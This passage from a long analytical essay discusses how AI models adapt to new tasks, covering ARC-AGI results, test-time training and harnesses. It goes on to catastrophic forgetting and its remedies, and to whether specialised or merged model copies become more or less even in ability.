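The failures on that 20% of puzzles can't have come from a shortage of facts or text, because CompressARC solves them without either. Its design does include some useful assumptions about grids. But each CompressARC network solves one puzzle and can do nothing else, so its capabilities are about as uneven as they could be.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), also had no earlier training on text. TRM has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers, and uses each to improve the other over as many as 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

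The special designs of these models may matter less than their training on the test puzzles' worked examples. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small transformer matched both. Vakde trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on the public training puzzles and the worked examples of the test puzzles. The network learned all the puzzles together, with a separate set of learned numbers to identify each one.

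### The same result with fixed weights

A model can also adapt to a puzzle without changes to its weights. In 2024 Greenblatt, who later replied to Patel's essay, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle. His software ran the programs on the puzzle's worked examples, and GPT-4o corrected the most promising programs. On a set of hidden puzzles, GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly and 43% with this method. The gain was as large as any from test-time training that year.

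Models that reason at length before they answer then overtook both methods. OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on the public puzzles where Akyürek and colleagues' model had scored 47.1%. By late 2025, software from the company Poetiq had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% by having it check and refine its answers. That cost about $31 per puzzle, while NVARC, which used test-time training, scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle.

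ARC-AGI-1, the first edition, is no longer hard even for small, inexpensive models. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave GLM-5.3 Flash expert guidance and tested it on new versions of 25 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It solved 98% of them with fixed weights, though it could make eight attempts and ask for extra examples.

Four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen had the top score on the hidden puzzles, 91.25%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", which could mean either training or a search like Greenblatt's.

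One highly ranked system clearly relied on search. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write and test programs for each puzzle, while another agent reviews their solutions. They run on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit the contest's four small chips. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Some of its weights had been trained with reinforcement learning, but that training finished before the test began.

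ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the number people took on their first try. To score 100%, an agent has to finish every level in no more actions than the human standard.

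According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the best official result from a leading model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. By December the scores were far higher, but they depended heavily on the harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second kind, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compacts it when it gets long. These are results on the official leaderboard:

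| Model | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Neither harness trains the model on the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model instead adapted by writing down each game's workings as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of play. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

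Other systems make this approach explicit. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored about 99% on the public games in July, when official scores were still below 10%. Any game that scored under 80 got a second run with Fable 5, and the better score counted. Frieder's system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56%.

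A model can adapt to an unfamiliar task by training on each puzzle, or by using written reasoning, programs and notes. Test-time training closed a real gap in 2024, but that gap could also be closed without changing the model's weights.

### Knowledge or harness

Chollet and colleagues at first saw test-time training as a way to recombine what a model already has. They wrote in 2024 that the weights contain a vast number of specialised building blocks, which a little extra training combines in a new but fairly shallow way. They expected the method to become the main way language models handle tasks outside their training, and to become popular from 2026.

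A year later they put more emphasis on knowledge. They argued that AI could reliably automate a task if its training data covered the subject well and something could check the answers. They think AI reasoning depends on knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not, and that this leads people to call AI, imprecisely, "jagged intelligence". This is close to the second premise, which also traces unevenness to what developers can train and score.

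Chollet and colleagues suspect that high scores on the first two editions of ARC-AGI partly reflect familiarity. When they gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so its training had evidently included a lot of ARC material. They could not say how much this helped. If it helped a great deal, part of the gap closed through practice before release, and the model had less to work out on each puzzle.

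ARC-AGI-3's new format was meant to remove that advantage, and at first scores collapsed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a different explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly at these simple-looking games. OpenAI found that its score tripled when the harness retained its reasoning and compacted long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

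ARC Prize's own results support OpenAI's criticism of the test, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming it. Keeping the earlier reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, so much of what looked like an inability to learn new games came from losing what the model had already worked out.

The lower scores still measure something relevant to a job. An agent limited to its own notes has to judge what it will need later, just like a worker who will return to a project after a month. GPT-6.2 Astra does much worse than Claude Fable 5.2 under this limit, although Astra gets a perfect score when the software preserves its reasoning.

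### What remains for the next puzzle

None of these scores shows that a system accumulates skill from puzzle to puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues' model trained a separate add-on for each puzzle, so it was no better prepared for its hundredth puzzle than for its first, and it would have had to train again if the first puzzle had come back with new grids. When all the puzzles shared one add-on, the model solved 22 instead of 29. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the puzzles look alike, so what the model learns from one can conflict with what it learns from another. A shared add-on did help on BIG-Bench Hard, where written instructions distinguish the tasks.

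Lenton and colleagues built *Continual-ARC* to test directly whether learning accumulates, and they use the same scale to compare learning stored in notes with learning stored in weights. An agent works through 200 grids based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule appears eight times, always with new grids and often after a long gap. The agent loses one point for each worked example or wrong answer, and 16 for a complete failure.

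After the 200 grids, Lenton and colleagues freeze the system and test it on new grids for the 25 familiar rules, then on 100 puzzles it has never seen. They compare its costs with those of a copy that keeps nothing from earlier grids:

saving = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / cost without memory

| System | Familiar rules | Unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with its own notes | −1% | −1% |
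| Qwen3.5-9B with saved copies of earlier examples | 37% | −1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, told to save a tested program for each rule | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with trained weights | 57% | 29% |

The 7% is within the margin of error, so only training the weights clearly helped with unseen puzzles. Notes helped with familiar rules if the agent had precise instructions about what to save. An agent that decided for itself what to save could fail. For example, GLM's harness stored a rule for every puzzle but displayed only six entries at a time, selected before the next puzzle was known. It showed the model the right rule only 40 of 154 times.

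To train Qwen's weights, Lenton and colleagues had Qwen play while GLM, a stronger model, supplied its own reply at each point. They then trained a small add-on to imitate GLM's replies and, unlike Akyürek and colleagues, kept the add-on. Qwen then solved about 50 of the 100 unseen puzzles, up from 18.

Some of that improvement came from learning to use the harness, which at first made Qwen worse. The untrained model solved 31 puzzles without the harness. Even with expert guidance in the harness, it never solved more than 33, so the training must also have taught it something about the puzzles. More variety helped up to a point. The saving on unseen puzzles rose to 40% when the system served two users, with 25 rules each, but was 39% with four users.

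This is better evidence for premise 5 than any result from per-puzzle training, because the improvement lasted and extended to puzzles the model had not practised. However, it required a stronger model as a teacher, which the best model at a given kind of work does not have. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which don't need a stronger model, but neither worked.

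The transfer was also between similar puzzles, since the familiar and unseen ones share many building blocks. Both tests used only ARC puzzles, so they could not show whether Qwen had become better or worse at reading a contract or counting rings in a picture.

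## Forgetting as a source of new unevenness

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by later training. If learning on the job caused it, a model that kept its new weights would also keep the damage. Premise 5 could then fail even where feedback was plentiful, because the model would lose some skills while learning others. The lost skills would probably be ones that nobody at that job was using or checking.

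### Why new training damages old skills

A neural network has one set of weights, and many of them serve several tasks. Training on a new task changes the weights to reduce the error on the new examples. The old examples are absent, so the measured error doesn't include any damage to the old answers.

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show how learning a new task causes forgetting of an old one. The model multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. On the old task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 3. The model has learned w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, so it answers correctly. On the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 5. Because the second input is 0, w₂ has no effect on the answer, and training changes only w₁. Raising w₁ to 5 makes the new answer right but changes the old answer from 3 to 6.

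The model could have done both tasks, since w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −2 would give the right answer for each. But nothing in the new data causes training to lower w₂.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found something similar in language models. They froze different parts of the models during training and traced much of the forgetting to the weights that score each possible next token. The damage was concentrated in the scores of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next relative to all the others, so the relative score of a token that never comes next tends to fall. A one-line change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights.

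Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989 with an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a small network on 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two. Accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

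People forget more gradually. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs little by little.

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge it needs. French reports that some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases where the loss was more thorough.

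### Measuring what a model loses

Researchers measure forgetting by training a model on several tasks in turn, called stages, and testing it on all of them after each stage. The scores form a forgetting matrix, in which R(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i. Row 0 is the model before any of this training. Here is an invented example:

| | Contracts | Page layout | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
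| Before training | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| After training on contracts | 80 | 42 | 30 |
| After training on page layout | 74 | 70 | 34 |
| After training on counting | 68 | 64 | 60 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced measures of how learning one task affects others. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average effect of later stages on tasks the model has already learned. Forward transfer (FWT) is the average effect of earlier stages on tasks it hasn't yet trained on. With K stages, a common version is:

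BWT = Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)] / (K − 1), summed from k = 1 to K − 1

FWT = Σ [R(k−1, k) − R(0, k)] / (K − 1), summed from k = 2 to K

In the example, the score on contracts fell from 80 to 68 after the model had learned that task, and the score on page layout fell from 70 to 64. Backward transfer is (−12 − 6) / 2 = −9, and a negative value indicates forgetting. The page layout score had risen by 2 points, and the counting score by 4, before the model trained on those tasks, so forward transfer is (2 + 4) / 2 = +3.

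This model forgot a good deal but still became more even. The standard deviation of its three scores fell from 12.5 to 3.3 because training raised the weak skills far more than it lowered the others. Forgetting can also make a model less even. If the same training had lowered the model's translation score from 75 to 35, neither measure would have shown it, because translation was not one of the stages. To find out whether learning makes a model more uneven, a tester also has to measure abilities unrelated to the training.

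### Replay, penalties and add-ons

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data so that errors on them count again. If the two-weight model trains on both examples together, it reaches w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −2 and gets both answers right.

A little replay can prevent most forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained language models with 7 to 8 billion weights on one task after another. In the hardest case, backward transfer (the change in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones) was −13.93 without replay, −2.29 with a replay budget of 1%, and −0.65 with a budget of 10%. The replayed responses were the model's own, and at the 1% budget this left 46% less forgetting than ordinary replay.

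A firm that adapts a commercial model doesn't have the developer's original training data to replay, but a language model can write text that resembles what it trained on. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) proposes replaying such text, and finds that replay also allows training to take large steps without much forgetting. Without replay, smaller steps reduce forgetting, but training then needs many more of them.

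Another remedy needs no old examples once the new training begins. Elastic weight consolidation, from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), makes it costly to change the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. When the model finishes the old task, the developer records every weight and estimates how much the old task depends on it. Training on the new task then minimises:

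L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

- L_new is the error on the new task.
- θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of the old task.
- F_i is the estimated importance of weight i to the old task. It is large if a small change in the weight would greatly alter the model's predictions there.
- λ (lambda) sets how much protecting the old task matters compared with learning the new one.

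In the two-weight model, both weights affect the old answer equally, so F is 1 for each. If L_new is the squared error and λ is 2, training stops at w₁ = 3.5 and leaves w₂ at 1. The new answer is 3.5 instead of 5, and the old one is 4.5 instead of 3, so each is off by 1.5. The penalty treats each weight separately, so training doesn't lower w₂ to make up for raising w₁. The method works better in a large network with many weights that the old task barely uses, since the new task can use those.

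A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, as Akyürek and colleagues did for each ARC puzzle. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly, and a separate add-on for each job keeps the jobs from interfering with one another. But the harness must choose the right add-on for each request, and what the model learns in one job doesn't help with the next. An add-on can also harm other abilities while it is in use. The bibliography *‘continual learning’ directory* lists a 2024 paper about the trade-off between learning and forgetting in a common type of add-on, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less".

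### Learning from the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on other people's answers, even when the model learns the new task equally well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, trying dozens of settings for each method. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

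Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour. They demonstrate this with a small network that has to indicate whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. If the digit is even, any even digit counts as a correct answer. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network originally answers "4" with probability 60%, "8" with 10% and some odd digit with 30%. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely. If the correct answers keep their original proportions, the network ends at about 86% for "4" and 14% for "8". Fine-tuning on examples that happen to use "8" for every even digit pushes "8" toward 100%. Both networks are always correct, but the second has moved much further from the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new answers from the original ones is about ln(1/0.7)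 = 0.36 for the first network and ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 for the second.

A closely related divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose fine-tuning examples that kept the network as close as possible to its original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from keeping the model close to its original answers, which it tends to do because it starts from what the model already produces.

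Other studies support the pattern but leave its explanation less certain. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between the divergence and forgetting. It also found less forgetting when models were fine-tuned on answers from reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified model that even examples with correct content can cause forgetting, because the model also learns their style. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models trained on a sequence of tasks forgot little with reinforcement learning and much more with fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small model's internal structure but took longer to teach it the new task.

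### The size of each step

Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that much of the forgetting blamed on fine-tuning comes from poor settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually choose the rate that gives the best score on the new task. In one test of tool use, a gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities.

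Joshi and colleagues then chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in nine earlier abilities, averaged together. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, in percentage points:

| New task | Fine-tuning: gain, then loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain, then loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6, 1.4 | 37.0, 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5, 2.7 | 28.5, 2.1 |
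| US bar exam questions | 23.3, 9.9 | 26.7, 5.4 |

Fine-tuning did about as well as self-distillation on the first two tasks and clearly worse on the third. Self-distillation was also safer over a wider range of learning rates, but it could still cause severe forgetting if the rate was too high. A larger model, with 14 billion weights, behaved similarly.

This helps developers, who can run the tests, more than it helps an agent that updates itself at work. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training process, such as how far the weights had moved, but found none that distinguished harmful settings from safe ones, so someone has to test the old abilities. A few tests may be enough, because most abilities rose and fell together. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

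### Eight methods on the same model

Most of these studies compare ways of changing weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) also included methods that leave the weights alone. It tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning switched off:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The model's instructions, which it rewrites and keeps if they score well |
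| ACE | A playbook of short entries, edited a little at a time |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, by copying correct answers |
| SDFT (self-distillation) | All the weights, with the model from the previous stage as the teacher |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | All the weights, by making high-scoring attempts more likely |
| SDPO | All the weights, by favouring the model's better answers over its worse ones |
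| Cartridges | A small trained block that the model reads as if it were earlier context |
| In-place test-time training | Some of the weights, adjusted for each input and then reset |

In the first experiment, the model learned to choose software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each task. The three tasks had little in common, and each required its own answer format. An answer in the wrong format scored zero.

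GEPA learned fastest but also forgot the most, with its finance score rising by almost 40% during the finance stage and then falling nearly all the way back during the biology stage. ACE was slightly steadier but followed the same pattern. The weights did not change in either case. Later edits to the instructions replaced what had worked for finance, and some of the lost points may have come from answers in the wrong format. A harness could reverse this forgetting by saving the finance instructions and loading them for finance questions. A developer can also restore old weights, but would have to keep a full copy of the model or a separate add-on.

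Self-distillation (SDPO) was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above where they started. It improved in finance and biology and kept tool use at about 55 to 60%. Cartridges and in-place test-time training forgot less than the methods that edit instructions, but they also learned little, and their scores stayed mostly flat or drifted down.

The second experiment used the changed Wikipedia facts described earlier to test the opposite problem, a failure to replace outdated facts, which the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing." In this test, self-distillation damaged the model's recall of facts that had not changed.

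A cleaner version of the test, in the paper's appendix, gave different results. Many Wikipedia edits change only the formatting or order of an entry, so some of the "new facts" in the original data were not new. The original scoring also gave no credit for partly correct answers. After both problems were fixed, self-distillation no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts. But neither self-distillation nor fine-tuning taught the model the changed facts. Self-distillation preserved the model's old answers so well that it could not correct them. Reinforcement learning and SDPO did better, both reaching about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model on SDPO's measure. These scores are still low, and the results come from a single run.

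Self-distillation therefore did best when a model had to learn new skills while keeping old ones, and poorly when it had to replace something old with something new. A job involves both kinds of learning. An agent at the trade magazine has to learn page layout without forgetting how to write news items, and it has to stop following last year's style guide when a new one arrives.

In a third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. With self-distillation, accuracy on years the model had not yet seen rose from near 50% to about 62%. This suggests useful forward transfer, but each year had only 50 test reports, so when only one future year remained, a difference of six reports was enough to produce the gain. With reinforcement learning, the model got worse at this task,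 probably because share prices are so noisy that the training rewarded the wrong lessons.

The comparison is also limited because it used one small model and small test sets, and gave the methods different learning rates. In the first experiment, fine-tuning ran at a tenth of self-distillation's rate because the model collapsed at the higher rate. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that such choices can decide which method looks best.

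### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting because the network may do worse on new tasks whether or not it forgets old ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and with some settings they did worse. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk over about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps it failed every time, even though its surroundings had not changed.

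Many of the networks' units had stopped responding to any input. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each training step, so that some are always ready to learn something new. Penalising large weights also helped and kept the image networks learning for at least 5,000 tasks.

Loss of plasticity would make existing gaps permanent, though it wouldn't create new ones by itself. An agent that spent its first year learning to process invoices might then be unable to learn page layout, so its skills would depend on which job came first. Nobody has shown this in a large language model. Dohare and colleagues used much smaller networks because a systematic study of language models would have cost too much.

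### Lampinen and Sutton on what remains

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that the field spent too long on forgetting. He points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages, from predicting web text to reinforcement learning, and that the models would not work if each stage wiped out what they learned in the last.

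He gives two main reasons for this. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights. Networks with broad prior training also forget less than those trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with network size. French's review described an early version of the second effect, where networks with some prior training on a well-structured subject could learn more of it without catastrophic forgetting. Much of the field's pessimism came from small networks trained from scratch, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also notes.

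Lampinen adds that forgetting is often shallow. Studies have found that it affects the last layers most, while earlier layers still contain information about the old task. Retraining the last layers can restore the skill.

Lampinen thinks the larger problem is weak transfer. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, but they can't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as one would expect after so much training. They often learn well in context, but there is no dependable way to carry what they learn beyond that context. Lampinen suggests that combining notes, retrieval and self-distillation might be enough. Otherwise, developers may have to remove the sharp division between learning in context and learning in the weights.

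Weak transfer can make a model more uneven even if it forgets nothing, as in the earlier example where the model improved only at coding and contracts.

Lampinen's argument from training stages is persuasive, but a developer chooses the data and settings for each stage and tests the result, and an agent learning on the job might not. More training before release may not always help. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that very long initial training can make a model forget more when a developer later fine-tunes it.

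Richard Sutton still sees forgetting as a central problem, but he thinks the kind of solution it needs is known. In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he called forgetting "totally curable" and described a solution with two parts. First, each weight would have its own learning rate, which the network would also learn. Most rates would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that needed to change. Second, the network would get a steady supply of new random units, as in continual backpropagation.

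Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, said in the same interview that with today's methods, an update based on one example damages what the model already knows. Cursor avoids this by combining data from many users in each update, but an agent in one job has only a single stream of experience. Javed doesn't think the new methods could just be applied to an existing model, because a network has to learn its learning rates from the start. The approach is still a research plan, and he and Sutton hope to show within the next couple of years that it works. If it does, it would stop new learning from damaging old skills, but it would not by itself give a model practice at skills its job never uses.

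### How much rougher a large model would become

In Joshi and colleagues' better cases, the model gained about 30 points on the new task and lost an average of 1 to 3 points elsewhere. Because the gain was so much larger than the losses, whether the model became more or less even would depend mainly on whether the new task had been one of its weaknesses. A loss of 3 points is also small compared with existing differences, such as GPT-6 Astra's gap between physics and counting.

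The bar exam result is more worrying because the losses were uneven. Most fell on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions or a refusal of a harmful request, while multiple-choice scores changed much less. Fine-tuning on the bar exam lowered scores by an average of 9.9 points across nine abilities, five of which involve writing. If the four multiple-choice scores had not changed at all, the other five would have fallen by about 18 points on average. That would be a real increase in unevenness, and it would confuse users, because the model could still pick the right answer from a list while getting worse at producing one.

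Small losses could also add up over hundreds of updates. Joshi and colleagues found no catastrophic forgetting after three tasks in a row, and the small Gemma model in the DEAL experiments kept its general abilities through 2,000 office tasks. But both tests were far shorter than years of work, and all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models probably forget less, if Lampinen is right, but nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model.

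Forgetting is therefore unlikely to make a large model's abilities much more uneven if its developer makes the updates, replays some old data and tests a broad range of abilities before each release. The risk is greater for a private copy that learns from one firm's work. The firm might accept some losses to get a specialist, but the copy could also lose skills without the firm noticing. For example, an agent that spent a year working on contracts might get worse at writing code, and nobody would find out until someone asked it for a program.

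## Copies that specialise, and whose abilities are being compared

A developer may not mind if a private copy loses skills that the firm using it never needs, because another copy may meanwhile have been practising them. Copies that learn in different jobs develop different strengths and weaknesses, so whether learning makes "the model" more even depends on whose abilities one measures.

### One copy, the whole set and a merged model

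Suppose that three customers each put a copy of the same model to work. A law firm uses its copy for contracts, a publisher for page layout and a laboratory for counting cells. Each copy improves at its own job and forgets nothing. These are invented scores out of 100:

| | Contracts | Page layout | Counting | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 60 | 50 | 40 | 8.2 |
| Law firm's copy | 90 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
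| Publisher's copy | 60 | 88 | 40 | 19.7 |
| Laboratory's copy | 60 | 50 | 86 | 15.2 |
| The set (best copy for each task) | 90 | 88 | 86 | 1.6 |
| A merged model that keeps half of each gain | 75 | 69 | 63 | 4.9 |

Every copy has become more uneven than the released model, but the copies taken together have become almost perfectly even. The merged model, a single set of weights that combines what the copies learned, falls in between.

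The set is even only because the three jobs differ. If all three customers were law firms, the set would score 90, 50 and 40, the same as a single copy. The set also helps only people who can reach every copy. O'Neill and Partridge predict thousands or even millions of specialised models, with software that sends each request to the right one. Without such software, a lawyer who asks her firm's copy to count something gets a model that scores 40 at counting.

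### People as specialists

O'Neill and Partridge also point out that people's knowledge is far patchier than a language model's. A surgeon doesn't usually also know tax law, fluid dynamics and Mandarin. Ilya Sutskever made a similar point to Patel in November 2025, saying that "a human being is not an AGI" because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning for the rest. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could become a programmer or a doctor.

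If lifelong learning makes people specialists, it is odd to expect it to even out an AI's abilities. A surgeon's abilities are surely more uneven at fifty than at fifteen. The surgeon is a good counterexample to premise 5 if the premise is about one learner's abilities at one time.

The premise could instead be about what a learner can learn, since the future surgeon could have become a lawyer. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI that can do tasks from AI that can learn to do them, and prefer to judge AI by how fast it learns a new task. A tester could give fresh copies of a model many unfamiliar jobs and record how long each copy takes to reach a given standard. If the model's ability to learn were even, the copies would take similar times, however specialised they later became.

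Learning on the job doesn't guarantee that kind of evenness either. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even people's ability to learn is specialised. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet he plays far worse than programs that aren't especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, but Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. The same limits apply at work, where the online shop's agent would learn refunds far faster than contracts, even if it could in principle learn both.

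Comparisons between AI and people often set one model against many people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties and reporting what share of a human sample it beats on each. A single person might well fall below the median on several. Comparing one copy of a model with one worker, or a set of copies with a workforce, would be fairer.

But specialisation doesn't account for all of a model's unevenness. A surgeon who knows no tax law can still count the rings in a picture, because people share basic everyday skills and daily life keeps them in practice. Released models lack some of these skills, and a copy that only reads contracts would have no occasion to learn them.

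### Averaging the copies' weights

Copies of a model might be able to merge what they have learned, which people can't do. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reports Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents could do different jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would then train on all of them in batches.

The simplest way to pass on lessons is as notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with a context window of a million tokens that does ten tasks a day. Each task needs about half the window and adds 1,000 tokens of notes, so the notes fill the other half in 50 days. A newer model then inherits the notes and compresses them. This could work for one company. But if the copies at a thousand companies all added to the same notes, they would fill that space in just over an hour.

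Another way is to average the changes that each copy made to its weights:

θ_merged = θ₀ + (c/K) Σ (θ_k − θ₀), summed over the K copies

- θ₀ stands for the weights of the original model, and θ_k for those of copy k.
- c sets how much of the average change the merged model receives.

If one copy raises a weight by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the average change is zero, and the merged model loses what each copy learned. If only one copy changes the weight, the merged model keeps half of the change. Researchers call this kind of loss "interference".

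Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tried 22 merges of models from four families. Fifteen were harmless, and some of those beat the original model, but seven ended up far worse than it. One of the seven combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, each with 7 billion weights. These are their scores, with a row added for the set:

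| | School maths | Competition maths | Coding (HumanEval) | Coding (MBPP) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 | 17.7 |
| Coding specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 | 14.9 |
| The set (better specialist on each test) | 83.8 | 53.6 | 59.8 | 68.4 | 11.3 |
| Merged by averaging | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 8.4 |
| Merged with PRISM | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 | 18.9 |

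As in the invented example, the set is more even than either specialist. But the most even model in the table is the ruined one, which is bad at everything, so a low spread is worth having only if the scores are also high.

PRISM, Lee and colleagues' repair method, kept only the largest changes in this merge, about 0.1% of them, and shrank those. This prevented the collapse, but mostly by keeping the merged model close to the original, and much of the specialist's skill at competition mathematics was lost. The repaired model's abilities were also less even than those of either specialist.

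Copies become harder to average as they diverge. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the team's measure of interference still predicted that averaging the two would do no harm. The team then trained each copy on up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each improved in its own field, but the averaged model scored 20.3 points below the original. Copies that had learned separately for years could have the same problem, unless they often merged what they learned.

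### Specialists as teachers

Distillation is closer to what Millidge suggested. It works like self-distillation, except that the specialist in each question's field teaches the student. Developers already do this before release. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe training specialists and then distilling them into one model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing so with twelve specialists, each "neither balanced nor deployable alone".

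The method can lose a lot. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, trained six specialists from one model and measured how much of their improvement a single student could recover:

recovery = (student's score − original score) / (specialists' score − original score)

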